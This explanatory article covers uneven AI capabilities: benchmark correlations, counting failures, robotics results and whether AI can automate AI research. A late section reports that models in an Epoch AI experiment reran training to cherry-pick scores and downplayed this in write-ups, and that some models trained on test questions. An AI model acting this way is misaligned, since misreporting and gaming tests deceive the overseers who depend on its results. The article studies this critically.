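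A third possible outcome is that a model is always right with commas and always wrong with spaces, at the same length. That would point to fixed errors like those Venkatesh found, which neither more tries nor a vote among them would correct. The countdown prompt, which puts a number beside each word, shows that models can keep a long count of words they write themselves when the text marks their place. The proposed test would show whether they can do the same for text that someone else has written. It need not be expensive, since Dai and Fan spent about $200 on running the commercial models in their study.

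## Whether results on one task predict results on another

Even a clear result from that experiment would apply directly only to rows of symbols and words. Someone who wants a model to check an invoice or shorten a report needs to know how far success on some tasks carries over to others. Researchers call this carrying over generalisation. Comparisons of many models suggest that success carries over to a large extent, but tests that change one detail in a question suggest that it sometimes doesn't carry over at all.

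### A general factor behind many scores

When Google released Gemini 3, it published the model's scores on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The benchmarks covered very different subjects, but a model that improves on one usually improves on most of the others. Similarly, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the results have in common the general factor.

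To look for a general factor in language models, researchers put the scores in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and subtract each column's average. A method called principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that differs most from model to model. If one such sum explains most of the differences, each score is roughly

average score on the benchmark + weight of the benchmark × general level of the model

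Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that the largest component accounts for about half of the variation in benchmark scores. The main benchmarks all have positive and fairly similar weights on this component, from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest part of a mathematics test. Many models had not taken every test, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on the closest matches in the data, which may make the scores look more uniform than they are. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) also found strong positive correlations, using 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks.

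A simpler method is to check whether two benchmarks rank models in the same order. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the better of two models on one benchmark is also better on another about 77% of the time. The figure is 80% within a category and 75% between categories, so covering the same subject makes surprisingly little difference.

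These correlations are partly due to the models' ages. One of the benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a shorter period may correlate less. For someone choosing between two current models, 77% is probably too high.

A general factor also has more than one possible cause. Scores would rise together both in what Epoch AI's analysis calls a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and in a "contingent" world, where developers work separately on many abilities because customers want them all.

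The analysis finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much smaller component, on which several Claude models score highest. This component gives positive weight to tasks where a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weight to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. It is only borderline significant, but later results agree with it. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' results in each subject with their general level. The advantage in software engineering persists in recent models, while the shortfall in mathematics has shrunk to within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Since Anthropic has concentrated on programming, this suggests that extra skill in one area spreads only partly to another. Similarly, in 2024, models with extra training in programming counted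 letters no better than general ones.

Epoch AI suggests testing the two explanations with an unusual task that developers are unlikely to have trained models for. Counting rows of identical symbols may be such a task. GPT-5.6 Sol lost count much sooner than the older GPT-5.4, so developers can apparently improve a model overall without improving this ability.

An analysis can only find abilities that its tests measure, so a collection with no counting test cannot show that counting is a separate ability. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one earlier study found three factors in language models' scores (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) while another found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that don't cover all the relevant abilities.

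### Why a general factor allows odd failures

Three invented models show how scores can be perfectly correlated even when every model fails one of the tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Exact counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| B | 60% | 65% | 10% |
| C | 80% | 80% | 15% |

Every test ranks the models in the same order, and a single factor explains all the differences between them. Yet model C, which scores highest on every test, gets 85% of its counts wrong. The analysis cannot reveal this weakness because it subtracts each test's average before looking for a common pattern. C's good mathematics score predicts that it will count better than A and B, but not that it will count well.

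Epoch AI's general index, which combines 41 benchmarks, has the same limitation because it measures difficulty by how well other models do. A task that nearly every model fails counts as hard, even if a child could do it.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, points out that most people do nearly perfectly on some abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single score can't rank people and models correctly on both kinds of test, so the Lab gave each model and each group of people separate scores for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. These four scores predicted results left out of the calculation much better than a single score did.

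The results are good evidence that one score is not enough when people are included, but they only weakly support the claim that models have these four abilities in particular. The researchers had results for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark. Without extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as other people at everything, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. Even with those assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently.

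Benchmark scores also don't show which questions a model gets wrong. Two models that each score 90% may fail different questions, so a user can't tell from the scores which model is more likely to answer a particular question correctly.

### What people infer from a single answer

People usually judge a model from a few answers instead of a table of scores. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how they do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

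For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict. People were more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one, with predicted chances of 46% and 32%. In one example, a correct answer to a simple question about colour barely affected expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer lowered them. Someone who sees a model miscount letters may likewise expect less of its programming, although many models that miscount can program well.

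Vafa and colleagues then scored how well people's expectations matched the results of eight models from 2023 or earlier. For each question, the score before scaling was

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not, b is the probability that people gave to a correct answer, and α is the importance of foreseeing a wrong answer. When α is 1, the calculation represents a user who relies on the model if success seems more than 50% likely. When α is 99, the user requires 99%.

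| Model | 50% required | 90% required | 99% required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-4 ranked first when mistakes mattered little and last when they mattered a lot. They conclude that more capable models can do worse on the tasks people give them, because people trust them too much.

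The reversal in these figures is very small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means people gave it about a 62% chance of success on those questions, compared with 61% for Alpaca. The researchers estimated these expectations with their prediction model, using 500 sampled pairs of questions, so a one-point difference may be due to chance. The more reliable result is that people could not foresee the mistakes of any of the eight models, and that GPT-4's were no easier to foresee than those of much weaker models.

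### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

If models made mistakes only on questions that people find hard, users could rely on them for easy ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested this with 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming cities, answering science questions and rearranging information such as lists and timetables. The researchers rated each question from 0 to 100 by the percentage of people they expected to fail it, and calibrated the ratings with a survey.

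Accuracy fell as questions got harder for people, but the models also made mistakes on the easiest ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. No level of difficulty was free of errors, and the only exception was GPT-4's almost perfect performance on science questions up to medium difficulty. The newer models declined fewer questions and more often gave plausible wrong answers instead. People who checked the answers often accepted these mistakes, except on easy additions and many of the anagrams.

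How hard people find something can be a good guide to how hard it is for models within a task, even if it is a bad guide between tasks. These results therefore don't necessarily conflict with *Humanity's First Exam*, where models tended to do better on the skills that people found harder. Zhou and colleagues compared easier and harder versions of the same task, such as anagrams of five letters and of 15. Longer anagrams are harder for both people and models, but that doesn't show whether a model will do better on anagrams than on logic puzzles.

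The strongest model in the Nature study was GPT-4, and none of the models reasoned at length or used tools. In an online supplement, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues gave dozens of examples of similar failures in o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The examples show that such failures continued in late 2024 but not how common they were. By November 2026, the best models answered nearly all the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on a single try, so errors on easy questions have become rarer.

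Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that recent models' stated confidence has moved closer to their actual accuracy, but that their ability to tell which tasks they can solve has not consistently improved. If a model succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

### The same question with different numbers

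The "Alice in Wonderland" problem tests whether models that answer one question correctly also answer nearly identical ones. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) told models how many brothers and sisters a girl named Alice has, and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of sisters Alice has, because Alice is also his sister. The four versions of the question differ only in the numbers, which are all seven or less.

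A 2023 release of GPT-4 answered one version of the problem correctly almost every time and another almost never, in 60 tries at each. Its average of 48% does not show this gap, which remained when the model was told to think carefully. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, while most other models without long reasoning averaged below 40%.

The researchers also asked how many girls there were in total. The answer is again M + 1, but the models that had failed now did well on all four versions. Trouble reading the numbers, adding one or recognising that Alice is a girl therefore cannot explain the failures. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models did not recognise the versions as the same problem. On the versions a model usually failed, its most common answer was wrong, so choosing the most frequent of many answers would not have helped.

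Training on one version of a problem does not always help with another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the question became public, answered all four versions almost perfectly but did badly on a similar problem about Alice and her brother Bob. Training a small Llama model on the original question produced the same pattern. Earlier exposure to the question could therefore explain Claude's results, but this does not show that Claude was trained on it.

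Models that reason at length did better, but many still gave very uneven answers. The next table compares their results on a version about friends with their scores on two much harder tests, AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Models with "Distill" in their names are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Alice and friends |
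|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 60.1% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 58.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 65.2% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.7% | 49.0% | 15.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 10.7% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69.0% | 53.7% | 7.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 0.3% |

These eight models rank in nearly the same order on the two hard tests (rank correlation 0.90). The correlation with the question about Alice's friends is only 0.10 for the mathematics test and 0.43 for the science test. These low figures depend heavily on one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and rise to 0.43 and 0.75 without it. Eight models are too few to establish how strongly results on hard benchmarks correlate with results on simple questions, but the last row shows that a model can do well on hard mathematics and still almost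 always fail a simple problem.

Two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged over 70% on three problems of this kind, and their scores varied only slightly between versions of each problem, though they may have seen similar questions in training. The study tested none of the leading models of 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, those models still sometimes failed one variant of a question and passed the other three every time.

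In The Yale Review, Mitchell concludes from results like these that having one skill often predicts having similar ones in people, but not in AI. Mitchell argues that benchmarks mislead because models may have seen the questions in training, because average accuracy does not show whether a model can handle small changes, and because a model can be right for the wrong reason. For example, a network trained to recognise skin cancer was more likely to call a mark malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant marks often did. Tests designed for people also rely on assumptions that hold for human candidates but may not hold for models, such as that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet.

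Mitchell's claim is too strong as a general rule. Even between categories, the median rank correlation is 0.68, so results on one kind of task help predict which models will be better at another. The claim is more convincing for different tasks given to the same model, which those correlations don't measure. The Alice problem is a clear example for models up to early 2025.

### Rating tasks by the abilities they need

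The ADeLe (annotated demand levels) method predicts a model's result on a particular question from the abilities the question requires. An international team including researchers from Cambridge and Microsoft published it in *Nature* on 1 April 2026. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes its 18 scales, which include attention, reasoning and how unusual a task is.

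The researchers rate a large collection of questions from 0 to 5 on each scale. A simple sum would get a low rating for quantitative reasoning, and an Olympiad proof a high one. They then test a model on these questions and record how its success rate falls as the demands increase. The model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The 18 scores form its ability profile.

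To predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly, the researchers rate the question's demands and compare them with the model's profile. For example, a model that scores 4 for reasoning and 2 for specialised knowledge will probably fail a question that needs little reasoning but level 4 knowledge. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains that researchers can also train a separate program, called an assessor, to predict success on each question from the ratings of its demands.

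According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, including on unfamiliar tasks, and better than those of older methods. This figure is hard to judge because the article does not define it. If accuracy means the share of correct predictions, then predicting success every time would already be 80% accurate for a model that gets 80% of questions right.

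The profiles also help explain why studies disagree about whether models can reason. The same model can score above 90% on a "reasoning" test with low demands and below 15% on one with high demands. Many benchmarks also require abilities they are not meant to measure, as when a logic test depends on specialised knowledge.

This improves on both a single general score and human intuition because it accounts for what each question requires. But it can predict a failure only if one of the scales measures what makes the question difficult for a model. The four versions of the Alice problem require the same abilities and would presumably get the same ratings, yet GPT-4's accuracy on them ranged from almost 0% to almost 100%, so a profile could at best predict the average. Failures on a row of 300 identical symbols would be similarly hard to predict unless the ratings reflect how hard it is for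 a model to keep track of its position.

### Do strengths carry over to robots?

Controlling a robot tests generalisation to a less similar task, because it requires precise vision and movement as well as reasoning and programming. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models from Anthropic and other companies control of simulated robots and one real four-legged robot. The models' methods included setting the force of each motor, writing a control program and instructing a neural network that could already move the robot.

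The results depended heavily on the method. When the models directed a robot arm step by step in simulated kitchens, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Every model did considerably better when it worked with a network already trained for such tasks, although the network did better alone on familiar tasks. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote good programs for balancing the four-legged robot but did far worse when they controlled its motors directly. Their programming ability carried over to robots only when they could write a program, just as some models could write a correct counting script but could not count correctly themselves.

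A little extra information sometimes helped a lot. Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the arm tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a marker over the image and learn which object the marker was on and how far away that object was. A compass improved navigation for every model, but depth maps and most other additions to the images did not help. More thinking made little difference to most results. So the models often seem to have lacked information about position that reasoning could not supply.

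Models planned a route through a short L-shaped corridor more successfully after seeing a few attempts at it. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded even after 20 practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a specific sequence of moves rather than a general way of planning.

These tests are fairly optimistic, because in direct control the researchers paused the simulation while the models worked out their next command. The results still don't support a simple yes or no on whether abilities carry over. A prediction about robots has to specify the control method, just as a prediction about counting has to specify whether the model can run code.

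### A prediction for exactly 300 words

Suppose a library asks a model to write a notice of exactly 300 words about its new opening hours. The four explanations of uneven abilities lead to different predictions about the result.

| View | No thinking | Thinking | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding and missing working space | Almost always misses | Usually succeeds if it numbers the words | Succeeds if it runs a script and revises |
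| Limited tally | Misses, especially if 300 is beyond its counting capacity | Succeeds if each number is beside its word, but may miscount otherwise | Succeeds, because the script does the counting |
| Training data and rewards | Misses unless training rewarded exact lengths | Depends on whether training rewarded careful counting | Depends on whether it learned to use a script for writing tasks |
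| Human difficulty is the wrong yardstick | No fixed prediction, and ease for people is no guide | Needs its own test | Needs its own test, and success would not show that the model can count unaided |

When a model writes without thinking, its success at "about 300 words" is almost no guide to its success at "exactly 300". In the readability experiment of September 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast missed its targets by 7.5% on average, or about 22 words in 300. If such misses follow a bell curve centred on the target, the model will write exactly 300 words about 1.4% of the time. To succeed half the time, it would need an average miss of about 0.6 words.

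A model that can think first can draft the notice with a number beside each word, then copy it without the numbers. To succeed nine times out of ten, it can make only about one slip in every 2,850 words. GPT-4.1 came close to this reliability in 2025 with the countdown prompt, whereas o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 usually missed the word count on ordinary requests, even though both could think first. These results support the first view, that working space makes exact counting possible, and the third, that training decides whether a model uses that space.

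With code, the model can write a draft and run a script to count its words. If the draft has 307 words and the target is 300, the model has to remove only seven, far fewer than a typical model can count, and can then run the script again to check. If each revision had a 70% chance of reaching the right length, the model would succeed within three revisions 97% of the time, so the main risk is that it won't run the script.

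A leading model of late 2026 will therefore probably miss the word count without thinking, often hit it with thinking, and almost always hit it if it checks its drafts with code. This result would be consistent with the first three views, so further requests would be needed to separate them. If working space matters most, a model that can write exactly 300 words with thinking should do about as well at 293, and as well in a story as in a notice. If training matters more, it should do better with round numbers and familiar kinds of text. If the model can keep only a limited tally, success should depend on whether it numbers its words, and the difference should be largest when the target is higher than it can count. The fourth view leads to no specific prediction, only to the advice to test each kind of request separately.

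## Whether the unevenness lasts, and what follows for forecasts and safety

A prediction about a 300-word notice holds only while models keep the weaknesses it is based on. Some weaknesses have already disappeared. In 2024 most models miscounted letters about half the time, but leading models now rarely do so if they reason before answering. Whether the remaining ones disappear, and in what order, affects what people can expect from AI at work and how much harm it could do.

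### Results of repeated tests

Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found in *BELLMAN* that larger models generally keep closer to a requested word count than smaller ones in the same family. They wanted to shorten models' answers when servers were busy. To test whether models would keep to a set length, they had GPT, Llama and Gemma models summarise 100 technical papers at 19 lengths, from 100 to 1,000 words, ten times each, and compared the median length with the requested one. GPT-4o came closest overall, followed by Llama-3.3 with 70 billion weights and Gemma-3 with 27 billion.

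The wording of the request also mattered. Gemma-3 did best when the prompt asked for "exactly" the target number of words. The models kept to word limits better than token limits, although they generate text in tokens. This fits the view that training data matter, since people often write about word limits but rarely about tokens.

The median length can match the target even when most summaries miss it. If a model is asked for 300 words and its summaries are spread evenly between 250 and 350, their median is 300, though few have exactly 300 words. GPT-4o hit the exact length in only 1.3% of Xie and Lee's ordinary English requests. So size seems to improve approximate control, but the medians don't show that it makes exact lengths likely. They also come from models of different sizes, not successive generations.

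Tests repeated on newer models are better evidence of change over time. In Dai and Fan's counting test, the median capacity doubled between the 2024 and 2026 models, but Claude Opus 4.7 counted only a quarter as far as Opus 4.6. Tests of skills used in AI research show faster gains. The CORE-Bench and MLE-Bench results below come from *AI R&D Automation*, and the PostTrainBench results come from *LLMs training other LLMs*, an issue of the newsletter written by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

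| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the results of published papers (CORE-Bench) | GPT-4o, September 2024: 21.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025: 95.5% |
| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | o1: 16.9% | Gemini 3, February 2026: 64.4% |
| Training small models to do better on tests (PostTrainBench) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025: 9.9% | Claude Opus 4.6: 23.2% |

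Models have improved just as quickly at games. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best models struggled to win the strategy game Slay the Spire in early 2026 but won over 90% of their runs at the basic difficulty six months later.

A program can score all of these tests, so developers can train models to do well on them. The results show that a weakness can disappear quickly when someone measures it, but they are poor evidence about weaknesses that nobody measures.

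### Training on famous questions

A score can also rise because the test's questions or answers are in the training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a widely used programming test as increasingly contaminated in this way and recommends a different one. Ten weeks later, Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, still called SWE-Bench scores a reliable proxy for programming skill and reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 93.9%. Clark has other evidence of real skill, since most people he meets at leading laboratories now write code entirely through AI. But the contamination OpenAI describes makes it hard to know how much of the 93.9% reflects skill.

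Fresh variants, meaning new questions of the same kind and difficulty, can separate the two causes. Researchers need to give both the old and the new questions to both the older and the newer model. Then

general improvement = newer model's score on fresh questions − older model's score on fresh questions

and any extra gain on the public questions probably comes from familiarity. Suppose the older model gets 40% on both sets, while the newer one gets 95% on the public set and 55% on the fresh one. The public score rose by 55 points, but only 15 of them reflect a general improvement. Without the older model's result on the fresh set, nobody could tell whether the newer model's 55% was low because the fresh questions were harder.

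Variants are often harder. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review gives the example of Oliver, who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are small. The small ones still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but a solver may be tempted to subtract five. In 2025, researchers from Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on questions with such additions. Unfamiliar wording, the distraction or both could explain the drop. Changing only the names and numbers, as in the questions about Alice's siblings, is a cleaner test of familiarity.

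Developers can also train a model on a whole family of variants. Success on another variant is then real but may not extend beyond that family. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered all four versions of the original Alice question but did badly on the one about Alice and Bob. GPT-5.4 with thinking passed a harder test than "strawberry" by correctly counting letters in made-up words such as "waspbewwy". That is a general improvement in counting letters, though not necessarily in counting anything else.

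### Two opposite risks

Morris and colleagues point out that an uneven profile could make a model either more dangerous or less. A model with exceptional skill in programming or science but little awareness of context might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences. They call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend. But a model with serious gaps may need people's help to carry out a complicated plan, and those people could notice what it was doing. It would therefore be less likely to escape human control than a model with the same strengths but no such gaps.

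Both can be true of the same model, because they concern different kinds of harm. An accident needs only one badly judged action by a system that somebody trusted with too much. A long plan needs every step to work. Suppose a plan has ten steps and a model succeeds at nine of them 99% of the time, but at the tenth only 5% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole plan succeeds with a probability of

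0.99⁹ × 0.05 = 4.6%

If a person takes over the weak step and succeeds 99% of the time, the figure rises to about 90%. A gap in a model's abilities therefore gives some protection against the model acting alone, but much less against a criminal who can do the missing step or hire someone who can. The gap also protects only against plans that require the missing skill, and few dangerous plans require text of an exact word count.

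Morris and colleagues suggest watching a model's weakest abilities as well as its strongest. An attack with a biological weapon, for example, would require reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge, so an improvement in the weakest of these could be a warning even if the strongest had not changed. They expect a similar pattern in employment, where uneven models would mostly assist workers, while models without gaps might replace workers suddenly once the models became cheaper. These are hypotheses, and Morris and colleagues call for research on how jaggedness relates to actual risks.

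### Toner's case for lasting gaps

If unevenness gives some protection, how long it lasts matters. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives several reasons to expect the unevenness to continue.

Toner, like Karpathy, begins with tasks whose results are hard to check. Arranging a child's summer involves dates, reviews and friends' plans, and has no obvious score for reinforcement learning to use. She adds that some jobs depend on knowledge that nobody can paste into a prompt. A programmer can give a model the whole code base, but a colleague of Toner's who manages grants has to deal with awkward web portals and outdated guidance, and know whom to ask for an exception.

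Jobs also differ in whether anyone wants the AI to fail. A scientist using AI for research wants it to succeed, but people will try to trick a model that serves the public or the armed forces, for instance with instructions hidden in a document. Physical work is harder still to automate. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds parts for his experiments, finds out why they don't fit and builds them again. An experienced colleague could advise him by video, but the advice would draw on decades of handling equipment.

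Toner does not claim that any of this is permanently beyond AI. She expects abilities to arrive at different times and thinks the order will matter, because early changes affect who has the power to steer later ones. Teams of people and AI might then stay useful for a long time. She also argues that anyone who wants AI to help with cyberdefence or safety research should push for it now, since general progress may not produce that help in time.

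Miscounted words don't support this argument. A word count is easy to check, the model has the full text, nobody is trying to trick it, and the task isn't physical. By Toner's reasoning, this gap should be among the first to close, and closing it would not show that the other gaps will close too.

As a deeper reason to expect lasting gaps, Mitchell cites OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's statement, quoted in The Yale Review, that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." If so, each skill needs its own training, and new gaps will keep appearing when people try tasks that developers did not train the models to do.

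Recent results weaken the point about knowledge that isn't in the prompt, though they don't refute it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models realistic tasks from their workplace, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. AI had failed every task in a colleague's earlier attempt, but the two sets of tasks differ, so the scores don't measure the improvement exactly.

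Models have also begun to learn from experience. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game. New employees learn their jobs in much the same way, but a game has fixed rules and a clear result, which work in a university finance office often lacks.

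### The case that the important gaps will close

The best argument on the other side allows some weaknesses to remain. A model that miscounts words but reliably runs a script to count them is no worse off than a person who uses a calculator. Other software can cover many such gaps, and general progress may deal with more. AI could do the research needed to remove the rest. Morris and colleagues expect models to stay uneven, but accept that a sufficiently advanced system might improve its own learning until it had no relative weaknesses left.

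Progress of this kind could look sudden. *The Shape of AI* describes how one weak step can limit a whole workflow, and how fixing it can make many abilities usable at once. In the ten-step plan above, raising the weak step's success rate from 5% to 99% would raise the average across steps by only nine points, but the plan would go from almost always failing to usually succeeding. Someone who forecasts from average scores could easily miss that change.

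There is good evidence that AI already does much of the work of AI research. Clark argues that it has automated the programming, a major component of that work, and so speeds up everyone involved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a model carrying out the later stages of another model's training from a fairly vague prompt. It also reports Anthropic's statement that people make fewer than 10% of the decisions about direction in the work Claude does between major breakthroughs. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research were also getting harder to measure. *AI R&D Automation* puts the chance of automated AI research by 2028 at 60%.

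### Can AI do AI research?

AI research is a good test of both arguments because the best models are very strong at programming, one of its main parts. If that strength extends to the rest of the research, AI could soon start fixing its own weaknesses.

In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported an experiment by Epoch AI that tested the whole process. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model after pretraining. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced it.

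On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared the two methods after similar amounts of time. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also presented their results misleadingly. When they made little progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 described this in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention them in its write-up at all. Keeping the best of many runs can make a useless method look good. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average score about 1.5 points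 higher than a typical run.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. We can't tell from these results whether models have become more inventive, because the two may have remembered the method, as they might remember the answer to a famous question. A fair comparison would need another paper that none of the models had seen. The results do suggest that a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle, because even models that probably knew the human method did not fully match it.

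The 15% doesn't mean that Sol is 15% as good as a human researcher. The human method was chosen for comparison because it had worked, and many human attempts at such a method presumably fail too. One method in one area of research is also a small sample.

Broader tests agree that much is still missing. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, scored 13 models on 45 research tasks by

share of the gap closed = (model's score − starting score) / (best possible score − starting score)

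GPT-6.2 Astra did best, averaging 29.7%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pretraining tasks. However, the best possible score can be perfect accuracy or zero error, which people may not be able to reach either. Nobody can predict every next word of a text, for example, so low pretraining scores don't necessarily mean that human researchers would do much better.

PostTrainBench does include a human comparison. Human teams raised the untrained models' score from 7.5% to 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved about 6% of that gain and Opus 4.6 about 36%. Some of the models doing the training cheated by using the test questions as training data, so success on this test also needs checking.

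It is less clear whether models can produce new ideas. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found large differences between models in its own research runs but no fundamentally new method. But *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable introduced real innovations in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, while Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule.

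So far, Toner's argument fits the evidence better. Models automate programming far more completely than choosing and judging experiments, and this gap keeps researchers involved. But the scores have risen so fast that the gap is not a stable safeguard. Epoch AI's experiment also showed, on a small scale, both risks that Morris and colleagues describe. The models ran competent experiments and then misreported them, and people had to check every result before they could use it.

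### Consultants who trusted GPT-4

Such checks work only if people make them. The best-known evidence on this comes from the 2023 experiment with management consultants, which a journal published in full in March 2026. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023, so its findings about the model's abilities are out of date.

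The researchers gave 385 consultants up to 18 tasks in developing a new shoe, from suggesting ideas to writing a press release. They asked the other 373 to recommend a strategy for a company's brands, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. Everyone first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it.

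On the shoe tasks, GPT-4 improved nearly everyone's work. Harvard Business School reports gains of 31% for consultants who had scored in the lower half on the first task and 11% for those in the upper half. Specialists in shoe design later regraded the answers and found even larger gains.

In the strategy case, however, consultants without AI were right more often than those with GPT-4. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed a vital clue in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its wrong answer. Those who had also received the introduction did worst, but the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. Consultants with GPT-4 finished 18% to 30% sooner.

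Their wrong answers were also more persuasive. Graders who did not know the solution rated each recommendation's clarity and coherence from one to ten. Among the consultants who got the case wrong, those with GPT-4 scored roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points higher. A manager reading their reports would have had more trouble spotting the mistakes.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues adjusted the tasks in advance so that GPT-4 would do well on one set and badly on the other. The experiment therefore can't show how often real work includes tasks that GPT-4 does badly, and its evidence of harm came from a single case. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of that case with a later model, which might well find the clue. The lesson about people is more likely to last than the one about GPT-4, because good results on most tasks give users less reason to check the next one.

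### What a proof or a miscount can show

*On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) observes that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and that this tends to determine their whole outlook. The best might be a proved theorem, and the worst a miscounted word. How much either matters depends on whether someone can check the result and how much harm a mistake would do.

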